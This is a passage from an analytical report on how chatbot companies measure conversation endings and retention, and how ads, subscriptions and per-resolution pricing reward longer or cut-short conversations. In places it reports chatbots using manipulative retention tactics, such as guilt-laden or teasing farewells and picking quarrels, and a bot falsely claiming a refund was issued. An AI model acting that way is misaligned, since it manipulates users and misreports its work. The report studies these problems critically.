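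The constitution also gives a reason to be careful with the 500-point penalty. Askell and colleagues warn against training Claude to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. They think a model trained this way might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and then behave that way elsewhere. They present this as their current understanding of training and give no experimental evidence for it in that passage. If they are right, a heavy penalty for missed danger could make a chatbot recite helpline numbers and become a little colder in other conversations. Scoring whether a hand-off suited the person, not just whether it happened, would reduce that risk.

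OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) addresses time spent more directly. It describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. An hour of Spanish practice surely qualifies, but an hour of companionship might too, if the user says she enjoyed it.

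That commitment was in the version of the Model Spec before the October rewrite, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced. The new version is based on five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model may raise things the user might regret, but it should not treat its prediction of their later view as a decision they have already made.

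Applied to endings, this would let ChatGPT remind a student at two in the morning that she has an exam at nine. It would weigh against closing the conversation on the grounds that she would probably be grateful the next day. Claude's constitution leaves the model to resolve a similar tension between attending to a person's long-term wellbeing and avoiding paternalism. In ordinary conversations, both documents favour a closing remark over cutting the user off, but neither passage specifies how many more minutes of a user's evening a slightly better answer is worth.

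Companies already use written principles in training, unlike delayed ratings or a hard limit on manipulation. Anthropic says its constitution plays a crucial role in training Claude, and OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the Spec. Both admit that their models don't always comply. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

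Endings are a hard case for this approach. The examples in OpenAI's Spec are mostly short exchanges that mark a boundary, and OpenAI notes that they aren't meant to simulate a full conversation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult decisions. A reply such as "Tell me more about that" breaks no principle on its own, but it may be wrong three hundred turns into a conversation with a grieving user, even if it was what they needed in the third turn.

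The Spec also describes how the model should behave, not how the product should work, so a product team could still use return rates to choose between two models that follow it equally well. The principle would affect that choice only if the A/B test also counted good endings.

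## How can a finished conversation be told from an abandoned one?

A company has to recognise good endings before it can count them in an A/B test. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", which is close to the definition of a good ending. It also said that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

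The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI finds out whether people did what they came for. It mentions work on measuring "real-world usefulness over the long term", but gives no method or result.

The break reminder that OpenAI introduced the same day could provide some evidence. It has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and a tap on the second suggests that the user is satisfied and ready to stop. But it has no button for users who want to stop and haven't been helped, and people in short sessions never see it.

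### Does counting return visits bring engagement back in?

Return visits rise with use, so they are an engagement metric. They are a better metric than minutes of use because stretching out a single session doesn't increase them. But they count visits made for very different reasons together.

By return rate, a user who comes back is a success and one who stays away is a loss, whatever the reason. Suppose four men ask a chatbot how to fix a dripping tap. The first returns the next day because the tap still drips. The second fixed his tap and returns to ask about a blocked drain. The third returns because the chatbot ended by promising him a trick that plumbers don't share. The fourth, the only one counted as a loss, stays away because he fixed his tap and has no other problem.

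The period over which users are counted also matters. Few people have a new problem every day, so a daily target mostly rewards habitual use, while someone who uses a chatbot only when they have a problem could still count toward a monthly one. OpenAI tracks both daily and monthly users, but the growth target in its October 2025 staff memo was for daily users.

Long sessions and frequent returns don't always go together. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, examined the complete logs of 2,000 users of Zo, a social chatbot that Microsoft ran in North America from 2016 to 2019. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones.

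Brinkman and Grudin stress that the data are only correlational, so this does not establish a business case for short conversations. They also note that Zo remembered almost nothing between sessions, so people who had confided in it found the next day that it had forgotten them.

Averaging may explain part of the pattern. Someone who talked to Zo once, for two hours, has an average session of two hours, while a regular user's one very long session is averaged with dozens of short ones. People with few sessions will therefore be overrepresented at the top of any ranking by average length. This doesn't explain why the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions.

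The pattern also reverses for the most attached users. People who treated Zo as a friend averaged 12.2 sessions of 22.8 exchanges each, and those who treated it as a girlfriend averaged 10.2 sessions of 40.4 exchanges. Those who just wanted conversation averaged 4.0 sessions of 17.7 exchanges. The girlfriend group made up only about 2% of interested users, but a designer would worry about them most, and they scored well on both measures.

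### What search engines learned from people who didn't click

Search engineers faced this problem earlier. They used to treat a search without a click as a failure, which became less reasonable once results pages began to show the weather or a phone number directly. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, gave the name "good abandonment" to searches that end without a click because the results page has already answered them.

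The researchers, who worked at Google, sampled searches from the United States, Japan and China after which the user did not click or search again within 24 hours. They judged whether a results page could in principle have met the need behind each search. On phones, they answered yes or maybe for 54.8% of the American searches, 49.8% of the Chinese and 32.3% of the Japanese. On computers, the figures ranged from 19% to 31.8%.

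These are upper bounds. When the team checked the results pages Google had shown, the pages clearly or possibly answered 70% of those searches on phones and 56% on computers. One person had searched for the taxi fare into New York from La Guardia airport, which a results page could easily give, but the page Google showed didn't include it. The researchers also had to guess what each person wanted from a few typed words, because they had no access to the searchers.

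*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked people why they abandoned searches, including at the moment they did so. One in five abandoned searches had nothing to do with satisfaction. Sorting chatbot users only into those who finished and those who gave up would misclassify anyone who closed the app because their train had arrived.

Search companies could still use the idea without knowing why each person left. *Evaluating Mobile Web Search Performance by Taking Good Abandonment into Account* (Arkhipova and Grauer, 2014) describes a metric from the Russian search company Yandex that estimates the probability that the results page alone satisfied the user, and credits the page accordingly. A chatbot developer could score the last reply in a conversation the same way, whereas Chai's label always marked that reply as a failure.

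Conversations contain more text than searches, but they often don't reveal the outcome. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) covers 67 episodes in which people asked an AI about something they might buy. The outcome was unknown in all of them. In 49, the user wrote nothing more on the subject, and in the other 18, the user replied but never said that they had bought the item or given up on it.

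### When silence counts as success

Customer-service companies have to count such cases because they report how many conversations their bots resolve. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page for Intercom's bot Fin, defines two kinds of resolution. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies with something like "that helped", and assumed when the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help.

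According to the page, a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an assumed resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. More oddly, Fin also records a resolution if a customer asks for a human, Fin is set to collect some details first, and the customer then goes quiet. When bosbeest (2025) complained about the counting in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom confirmed that a reply from a human colleague doesn't cancel a resolution; only a request for help from the customer does.

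Intercom's rules exclude some failures. Intercom doesn't record a resolution if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered, and it removes a resolution if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* shows that companies can see confirmed and assumed resolutions separately, but the confirmed rate alone would be too low because many satisfied people never say thank you.

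Zendesk, another vendor, counts a resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI model judges that the bot's reply was relevant. Relevance is a weak test, since instructions for resetting a password are relevant to someone whose account is locked for a different reason but won't unlock it. When the bot answers an email by suggesting an article, Zendesk can count a resolution if the customer clicks the link and nobody writes again within 72 hours.

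In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a customer reported that about 30% of 100 tickets had not really been resolved. They also noted that staff may take longer than 72 hours to reply in busy seasons. If so, slow replies from staff improve the bot's score. This was one company's informal check, so the 30% may not apply elsewhere.

Better evidence on silent customers comes from chats with human agents. In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied people who typed a question while queuing and wrote nothing after an agent picked it up. These customers accounted for an average of 22% of conversations across 17 companies (range 3% to 70%). As far as the researchers knew, every company counted them as served.

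At one American telecoms company, the researchers trained a model to identify from the text which silent customers had left before the agent arrived. It classified 51.8% of them that way, or 12.6% of all conversations. A bot answers at once, so its customers don't give up in a queue, but they can still give up after a useless answer. A bot's true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at this company.

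### Why the wrong bot can look better

Suppose a shop's bot handles 100 conversations and 70 of them end without a human agent. The shop reports a 70% resolution rate. But 15 of those 70 customers give up, and another 10 come back later with the same problem. That leaves 45 resolved conversations, so the true rate is 45%.

The shop then tries a second bot that passes more people to staff. Now 65 of 100 conversations end without reaching staff, but 8 of those customers give up and 5 return, so the bot has resolved 52. The reported rate falls from 70% to 65% while the true rate rises from 45% to 52%, so a manager who relied on the reported rate would switch back to the worse bot.

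Even the 45% figure leaves out some good endings. If staff solved 24 of the 30 problems that the first bot passed on, 69 of its 100 customers got what they came for. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) describes a scheme that allows for such endings.

The paper labels a customer's task as success, failure, partial, appropriately transferred or appropriately out of scope, so a sensible hand-off doesn't count against the bot.

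### Finding the 25 failures

The shop could subtract **repeat contacts**, which would catch the 10 customers who came back and lower the reported rate to 60%. This would still miss the 15 who gave up, since they may have phoned a friend or put up with the problem. The shop would also have to recognise returning customers. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026), in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, had no customer identifiers for their 70,662 chats between a food delivery company's customers and human agents. They looked for people who opened a new chat by complaining that the last one had cut them off, then matched each by hand to an earlier chat, and confirmed 96 cases.

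Another 5,145 chats ended with thanks or a similar signal. The researchers could not place the remaining 65,421 chats, or 93%, in either group. Using a statistical method for data with few confirmed cases, they estimated that the company's system had closed about 19% of chats too early.

**Judging transcripts** covers every conversation and needs nothing from the customer. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) had GPT-5.4 read 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform and estimate each customer's satisfaction. Customers had rated 5.55% of the conversations, and the estimates correlated with those ratings at 0.47, compared with 0.36 for a simpler reading of the customer's tone.

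That is an improvement, but the model identified only 31% of the customers who gave a low rating, and about half of its warnings were false alarms. It correctly predicted whether a rating was good or bad 91% of the time, no better than assuming every rating was good. One customer thanked the agent, then gave the lowest rating and called the process "too convoluted".

If a judge caught the shop's failures at the same rate, it would find about 8 of the 25 and wrongly flag 1 of the 45 successes, for a reported rate of 61%. Training on labelled examples can help. In the food delivery study, a smaller model trained this way was best at recognising completed chats, while general language models did poorly. The judge also needs more than the conversation, because a bot that falsely says it has issued a refund leaves a transcript that looks like a success.

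A conversation's length is little help in telling whether it was finished or abandoned. In the complaints simulated for *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), weaker bots tended to lose customers early, but others kept customers talking for many turns without getting closer to a solution.

**Asking later** is the most direct method. A day after the conversation, the shop could ask the customer whether the problem was solved. About 1,060 answers from a random sample would be enough to estimate the true rate to within 3 percentage points, which is far less data than training a reward model requires. But the estimate will be biased if customers whose problem was solved are more likely to reply. If 8% of them reply and 2% of the others do, a true rate of 45% would be measured as 77%, so a paid random sample is safer than a survey sent to everyone.

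With a randomised comparison, the shop doesn't need to explain each departure. It randomly assigns each customer to one of the two bots, then checks outcomes outside the chat, such as whether the refund arrived or the customer kept the product. Interruptions and arriving trains affect both groups alike, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the bot. With about 800 customers in each group, the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 45% and 52%.

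The choice of outcome matters as much as the random assignment. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024) reports a randomised trial comparing an older support bot with a GPT-based one. One measure was the share of conversations that went to a human, which was 11.7% (165 of 1,413) for the two bots together. That share falls when a bot solves more problems, but also when more people give up before asking for a human.

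A shop can check its records to see whether a customer got a refund, but OpenAI has no record of whether a user's apology to their sister went well. For a general assistant, the best available method is probably to compare two versions in a randomized test, with a paid follow-up survey some days later. Transcript judging could then help find the conversations worth reading.

### Can a benchmark measure respect for a user's time?

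All of these methods need real users. Developers can use a benchmark, a standard set of tests, to check a model before release, but it measures how the model behaves, not whether it helped anyone.

*DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models for manipulative patterns, including attempts to retain the user. Each model answered 660 prompts once, and other language models marked the replies. The retention pattern was most common in Meta's Llama 3 70B, at 97%. The scores are mainly of historical interest because newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.

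*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 on 368 prompts covering 31 kinds of companionship behaviour, and sorted the replies into those that reinforced companionship, those that kept a boundary and neutral ones. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models.

Tests built on isolated prompts miss how a long conversation affects a model. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which users disclosed equally personal things at a given point but had different conversation histories. They scored the replies on INTIMA and two other benchmarks, with three language models as judges. Replies differed with the history, especially in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view, and the effect often lasted several turns after the user returned to small talk.

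The team also compared models with human supporters. On several behaviours, the two differed most consistently when the user was stepping back from personal subjects rather than opening up. Someone who is stepping back may be getting ready to leave, so a test of how conversations end should include that moment.

HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, also tests the effect of a developer's instructions. It put 15 models through 800 scenarios under three conditions, one of which told them to disregard human wellbeing. According to ForkLog, 10 of the 15 became harmful when given that instruction, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well. A good score under normal conditions therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in an app whose developer has told the model to keep people talking. ForkLog also reports that, even without harmful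 instructions, models encouraged users to continue after hours of conversation.

The largest recent effort is ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and its partners ran on ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated adults and teenagers. For each measure, the simulated users send messages meant to draw out a behaviour, and a language model judges the result by answering a yes-or-no question. Models showed helpful behaviours in 69% of evaluations and avoided harmful ones in 53%. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Luna a B− overall (0.71) and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ (0.69), but notes that these grades don't measure direct effects on users. The grades also cover matters such as creativity and factual accuracy, so they provide little evidence about how conversations end.

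Judges can also be too strict. *EUDAIMONIA* counts "Come back anytime" as an engagement hook unless the invitation is tied to a concrete task. A model trained to pass would learn to drop this ordinary courtesy. The loss would be small, but the courtesy would score much like a guilt trip.

Simulated users pose a different problem, because their instructions determine whether they can leave. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots reinforce one-sided attachment. Its simulated user must keep pressing even when the chatbot suggests talking to real people, and may end the conversation early only as a last resort. This is a sensible way to test whether a model gives in under pressure, but it can't show whether the chatbot can bring a conversation to a close, because the simulated user isn't allowed to be satisfied.

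*Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) comes closer to an adequate test of endings. Its simulated participants privately indicate whether they want to keep talking, and the test records the first turn when one of them wants to stop. It also labels why each dialogue ended, separating participants who had calmed down from those who withdrew, feared being hurt further or had run out of things to say. If the user first wants to stop at turn 6 and the conversation ends at turn 14, the chatbot has kept the user talking for eight turns too many.

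A company could calculate a similar measure from its own logs by counting the messages between a user's first goodbye and the end of the session. In the experiments with the companion Jessie, that count was far higher after a teasing farewell than after a neutral one. The measure covers only people who say goodbye, and some of them will have changed their minds for good reasons. But unlike session length or return visits, it is based on the user's stated wish to leave.

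## Who loses money when conversations end sooner?

A company whose chatbot accepted the first goodbye would be treating its users better, but whether it would also earn less depends on how it makes money. A subscriber on a flat fee brings in no extra money by chatting longer, and the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. A free user who sees ads may bring in a little more with each turn. In customer service, some companies charge per solved case, so they earn money when a conversation ends with the problem solved, or when it appears to be.

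### What advertising earns per turn

Sam Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month Go plan, in labelled cards below the answers. By October the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said ad revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure extrapolates from a shopping peak, so it may not last.

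A rough value for one more turn needs three numbers. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found an ad in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining inference cost*, works with a price of $25 per thousand ad views, or 2.5 cents per view, and a computing cost of under a cent per answer. If the cost is half a cent, one more turn brings in

0.13 × 2.5 − 0.5 ≈ −0.2 cents

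On these assumptions, OpenAI loses money on the turn. It would break even if one reply in five carried an ad, or if the ad price rose to about $38 per thousand views. The price was about $60 at launch, but by late March some buyers were seeing offers of $15.

Whether a longer conversation makes money also depends on its subject. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* covers prompts from people who might be about to buy something. At one ad in four replies, a turn earns about 0.1 cents after costs, so a long comparison of mattresses makes a small profit. A long conversation about grief, if it carries no ads, costs OpenAI half a cent per turn. Ads therefore give the company little direct reason to prolong the conversations that worry clinicians most, though people who confide in ChatGPT may also come back to it with shopping questions that do carry ads.

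Annual figures suggest a larger loss. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes a working paper in which Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze put ad revenue at about $1 per free user per year and computing costs at about $5. But OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply revenue of about $40 per free user. If costs stayed the same, the average turn would earn eight times what it cost, and a company expecting that has a reason to build users' habits now, even at a loss.

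Two features of ChatGPT's ad system affect how much a longer conversation is worth to OpenAI. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI's software infers a user's intent from several turns. A later turn may therefore attract a better-matched ad than the first. Advertisers can also pay by the click, and a click normally takes the user from ChatGPT to a shop, so OpenAI can earn money when a user leaves, whether or not the conversation ended well. Since September, however, OpenAI has been testing Sponsored Agents, which open a conversation with a business's own chatbot when a user clicks an ad (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*).

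### What became of OpenAI's promises

In January, before the first ads appeared, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers, that users would always have a way to avoid them, and that no ads would appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics during the test. It also stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

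The evidence on the first promise is reassuring so far. OpenAI selects ads separately from the system that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). SE Ranking found that in 96% of placements the answer didn't cite the advertiser as a source. An answer can favour a company without citing it, so this is only a partial check.

OpenAI has also kept its promise of an ad-free option. According to an OpenAI help page, users can avoid ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by staying on the free tier with fewer messages a day and no access to tools such as image creation. The free option comes close to an explicit exchange of ad views for messages.

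The promise about sensitive topics looks weaker. In SE Ranking's data, ads appeared on 28.7% of healthcare prompts. The company sells search-marketing tools and chose commercial prompts, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ads appear when someone describes symptoms or a suicidal thought. OpenAI had also made the promise only for its test. Still, readers of the January announcement would not have expected ads on more than a quarter of any set of healthcare questions.

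People outside OpenAI can't readily check its pledge about time spent, because the company's announcements about ads give figures for users, advertisers and countries but not for minutes of use. The pledge is also narrow. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, describes a cynical reading in which OpenAI optimises for retention, then for conversion to paid plans, then for revenue per user. The pledge as written would allow all of that, as well as the daily-user target that the head of ChatGPT set in October 2025.

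Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on models and safety guidelines, resigned in February over the ads. She argued that advertising gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", Gizmodo reported. According to The Decoder, she compared OpenAI to Facebook, which made strong promises about data protection and later weakened them under pressure from its advertising business. Her argument is about what advertising may lead OpenAI to do, and it doesn't show that the company has started training ChatGPT to keep people in conversations longer.

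OpenAI also has a commercial reason for restraint. Kaiser and Schulze compared countries where ChatGPT introduced ads with the European Union, which had none during the study. They estimated that unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops fell by 6–8% after ads arrived. Some people may have clicked ads instead of ordinary links, and others may have trusted the recommendations less, which would be worrying for a product that depends on trust.

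### Flat fees and metered ones

A $20-a-month subscriber pays the same for ten turns as for a thousand. At half a cent per turn, 20 extra turns a day cost the company $3 a month. The most extreme losses come from programmers. Contrary Research reports that some users of coding tools ran up bills of more than $35,000 in a month on a $200 plan.

A company that charges a flat fee may still lose money when conversations get shorter, because heavy use may lead people to renew, and a renewal is worth far more than a few turns cost. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses American card payments to estimate that major AI providers keep between 20% and 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next. If a provider keeps 30%, and the same share of its remaining customers leaves each month, a subscriber who renews pays for another ten and a half months on average.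 If the company keeps $15 of each month's fee after costs, the renewal is worth about $157. The extra 20 turns a day then cover their cost if they raise the chance of renewal by 2 percentage points.

A flat fee rewards good endings only if longer conversations have almost no effect on renewal. The effect may well be small. People who like a product tend both to use it more and to keep paying, but getting them to send a few more messages wouldn't necessarily make them like it more. In Chai's month-long test, the filter that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention.

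A company that charges by use loses revenue when conversations end sooner. OpenAI and its competitors sell developers access to their models by the amount of text processed. If a developer pays one cent for a turn that costs the model company half a cent to produce, the model company earns half a cent on each needless turn. But an airline that pays this way for its support bot has a reason to keep conversations short. That check disappears when a companion app charges its users this way, because the person paying is attached to the character.

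### The companion app and its few paying users

Character.AI earns little for an app that people use so much. Its chief executive said that users spend an average of 80 minutes a day on it, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, which gives a figure of 70 minutes for Instagram. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that the company's revenue was running at $30 million a year in July 2025. With 20 million monthly users, that is $1.50 per user per year.

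Character.AI and its infrastructure partners have said that the service handles over a billion queries a day, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. At that volume, each query brings in roughly a hundredth of a cent. The company halved its computing cost per token in January 2026, but a free user who talks all evening is still mostly an expense.

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites research showing that fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe. Even so, consumers spent $82 million on companion apps in the first half of 2025, and a year later romantic and adult apps alone took in $162.8 million in six months. The top tenth of apps took 89% of revenue in the 2025 data.

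An app that sells extra messages might prolong free conversations that lose money because some users will reach the free limit and buy more. Suppose it gives away 50 messages a day at a cost of 0.05 cents each, then sells another 100 for $1. The app store keeps 30 cents of each sale, and one in twenty people who reach the limit buys the pack.

| Where the conversation stops | Cost of free messages | Expected profit from the pack | Total |
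|---|---|---|---|
| After 40 messages | 2.0 cents | 0 | −2.0 cents |
| At the 50-message limit | 2.5 cents | 3.25 cents | +0.75 cents |

The last ten messages turn a loss into a profit. The app makes the most money if the free messages run out at a cliffhanger in the story or while the user and their AI partner are quarrelling. The woman whose AI boyfriend on BIMOBIMO kept picking fights ran out during one of them.

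An app can also restart conversations by having the companion write first. In the same example, an unprompted message costs 0.05 cents and a session that reaches the limit earns 0.75 cents, so the messages break even if one in fifteen brings back someone who reaches the limit. This calculation leaves out the cost of serving people who return but leave earlier, and any disturbance to the other fourteen recipients, who may have been trying to sleep.

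Large companies can offer chatbots that are less likely to make money on their own. Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps, as Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence*, so a turn with one of its AI characters can help it earn money even if no ad appears in the chat. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that large platforms can give such features away because they benefit from more use of their other products, while Character.AI has to pay for computing from a much smaller income. Advertising networks now offer smaller apps a way to place ads inside conversations, which would let them earn something from the 95% who don't subscribe, but would also give them a reason to want those conversations to last.

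### Getting paid for the ending

Customer service has the clearest case of a company that earns money when a conversation ends. Intercom charges businesses 99 cents for each outcome its bot Fin delivers, however many turns it took. Fin's billing rules set what Intercom earns from each kind of ending.

| What happens after Fin has answered | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | $0.99 |
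| The customer writes nothing more for 24 hours | $0.99 |
| The customer is frustrated and just leaves | $0.99 |
| The customer asks for a human | 0 |
| Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a human | 0 |
| Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end in a hand-off | $0.99 |

Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, says in its marketing page *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that Intercom charges for Fin only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. The actual rules allow a charge without that confirmation in some cases, which creates a temptation to close conversations too early.

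If 100 customers get an answer and leave without replying, Intercom earns $99. If the bot asked each of them whether the answer had worked, and 20 said no and asked for a person, Intercom would earn $79.20. Asking would be better service, but it would reduce Intercom's revenue from these conversations by a fifth.

The same prices can make a bot too slow to hand a customer to a human. When a case looks hopeless and the bot hands it over because the customer is frustrated, the vendor earns nothing. Five more turns might cost the vendor 5 cents and have a 10% chance of producing a billable outcome, for an average revenue of 9.9 cents. The vendor makes money on average by continuing, but nine in ten of these customers get five wasted turns.

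Better bots don't necessarily earn more either. The imaginary shop's first bot solved 45 of 100 cases, and its second solved 52. If all the returning customers went back to their old conversations, Intercom would cancel the charges for those conversations, and the shop would pay $59.40 for 60 outcomes with either bot. If they opened new conversations instead, the shop would pay for 70 outcomes with the first bot and 65 with the second, so Intercom would earn $4.95 more from the worse bot.

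None of this shows that Intercom trains Fin to keep cases too long or drop them early. Several of its rules work against that, including the refund for returning customers and the free hand-off on request. Intercom charges for planned hand-offs, so it has no reason to resist those, and a business can set its own rules for when Fin should stop working on a case. Businesses also buy Fin in bulk and can compare its count with their own refunds and complaints. A companion app user has no comparable records and probably isn't looking for any.

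Charging per resolution can also shrink a company's older business. Intercom used to rely on fees for each support worker who used its software, and its customers need fewer workers when a bot solves more cases. Sacra's *From Seats to Per-Resolution Pricing* quotes the company's leaders as accepting that they may have to "cannibalize a little bit of our seat business".

### Does manipulation pay in the long run?

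The usual business argument against manipulative goodbyes is that people eventually notice and leave. One person Vecchione and colleagues interviewed said that learning about the tactic in character chatbots "has started to push me away from those platforms". In the experiments on farewells, the harsher replies also raised people's stated intention to quit.

Let g be what a company gains from a manipulative reply today, δ the amount by which the reply raises the chance that the user leaves for good, and V the profit the company expects from that user in future. Manipulation pays when

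g > δV

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a rule of the same form for advertising: a company should show an ad only if the immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of a reply without one.

For the $20 subscriber, V is about $157, so a reply that raises the chance of leaving by one percentage point costs the company $1.57, more than a few extra messages could ever earn back. A free user of the companion app brings in $1.50 a year. If that user would otherwise stay for six months, they are worth at most 75 cents, and a one-point rise in the chance of losing them costs at most 0.75 cents. A plea that extends the conversation from message 40 to the 50-message limit earns 2.75 cents. The long-run argument therefore holds for customers who pay well and regularly, who are seldom the ones a companion app is trying to convert.

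The financial reason to let users go is weaker still when they are likely to leave anyway. Egan and colleagues found that even among people who pay for the major AI services, more than half leave within a year. A manager who expects to lose a user next month has little future profit to protect. Short tests add to the problem, because a week-long experiment captures all of g but misses most of the departures that δ represents. The teasing "one more thing" had no measurable effect on people's intention to quit, so its δ may be close to zero, in which case the tactic would stay profitable however much a company valued future profit.

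### The first company to let people go

A company that has decided to end conversations well might still hesitate to go first. Suppose two companion apps each earn $10 million a year. Ending late-night conversations at a natural stopping point would save either app $0.5 million in computing, but if only one did it, it would lose users worth $1 million a year to the other.

| | The rival ends conversations | The rival prolongs them |
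|---|---|---|
| **The app ends conversations** | $10.5 million | $9.5 million |
| **The app prolongs them** | $11 million | $10 million |

The app earns half a million dollars more by prolonging conversations, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both prolong them and earn $10 million each, when they would earn $10.5 million each if both stopped. An agreement or a rule binding both companies to stop would leave them better off.

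How well this describes the real market depends on why people switch. Egan and colleagues found that switching costs are low and that consumers increasingly treat the services as close substitutes, so a company that annoyed users by ending conversations could lose them quickly. But users can just as easily leave a chatbot that drags conversations out. They also found that switching rises around major model releases, which suggests that people move for better answers. For someone checking a tax deadline, answering quickly and then ending the conversation is part of good service, so competition should favour chatbots that do this.

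Ending conversations sooner is a more serious risk for companion apps, because the conversation is the product. A user who gets a friendly good night from one character can open another app and find one that will keep talking. Large platforms offer free characters, which makes it harder for a small company to charge for a calmer product. Users' dislike of being manipulated will help that company only if they notice the manipulation before they become attached.

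General assistants can be funded without advertising. Anthropic has stated that Claude will remain ad-free, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). That removes one reason to prolong a conversation, but Anthropic also sells subscriptions and metered access, so it still has a financial interest in whether subscribers renew and how much developers use Claude.

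### Ownership, published figures and a veto

Hitzig suggested that business customers, rather than advertisers, could pay for free users, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Criticism as ChatGPT Introduces Advertising*. Computing for free users would cost about $6 billion a year, assuming $5 per user and that nearly all of the 1.2 billion weekly users are on the free tier. That is about a sixth of the roughly $35 billion in revenue OpenAI projects for 2026, which is large but not absurd. But revenue isn't profit, and investors would have to accept giving up that money.

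Banning ads could hurt people who can't pay. In Ji and colleagues' mathematical model, ad revenue lets a company offer a useful service to users who would get nothing under subscriptions alone. Too many ads make the service worse for these users, so in some settings a moderate cap on advertising serves consumers better than either a ban or no limit. The model includes only one company and leaves out conversation length, so it can't show how much advertising a chatbot should carry. Its results do suggest that limiting how a company profits from long conversations may be better than forbidding it to advertise.

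A company's legal form can help it deal with investors. The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Flourish's maker, can cite its social purpose when they turn down revenue. But the legal form doesn't specify a success metric or pay for computing. If the company sets a daily-user target, its product decisions will still focus on that target.

Published figures would put more direct pressure on that target. OpenAI could report how long sessions last for its heaviest users and how many messages people send after a first goodbye, and an outside auditor could check the method. Outsiders could then see whether sessions grew longer as advertising expanded, which would make the January pledge much easier to test. Companies would learn to improve whatever figures they had to publish. For example, a chatbot could lower its count of messages after goodbye by steering people away from saying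 goodbye, so the auditor would need to be free to change the measures.

A separate safety team could also have the power to block a release. Its members' pay and budget shouldn't depend on growth, because every refusal would cause the product team a measurable loss. The team would also need numbers of its own, such as a limit on how much the number of messages sent after a first goodbye may rise from one version to the next. The staff who objected to HH in April 2025 had only their impression of it to counter the figures on how many users came back each day.

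## Do reminders, time limits and laws get people to stop?

Chatbot companies have mostly responded to worries about long use with product rules, without changing the success metric or the reward. Some rules suggest a break, and others end the session even if the user wants to continue. American states now require some of these rules, and from January 2027 New York will also ban certain replies that can keep a minor talking.

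### Who sets the limit?

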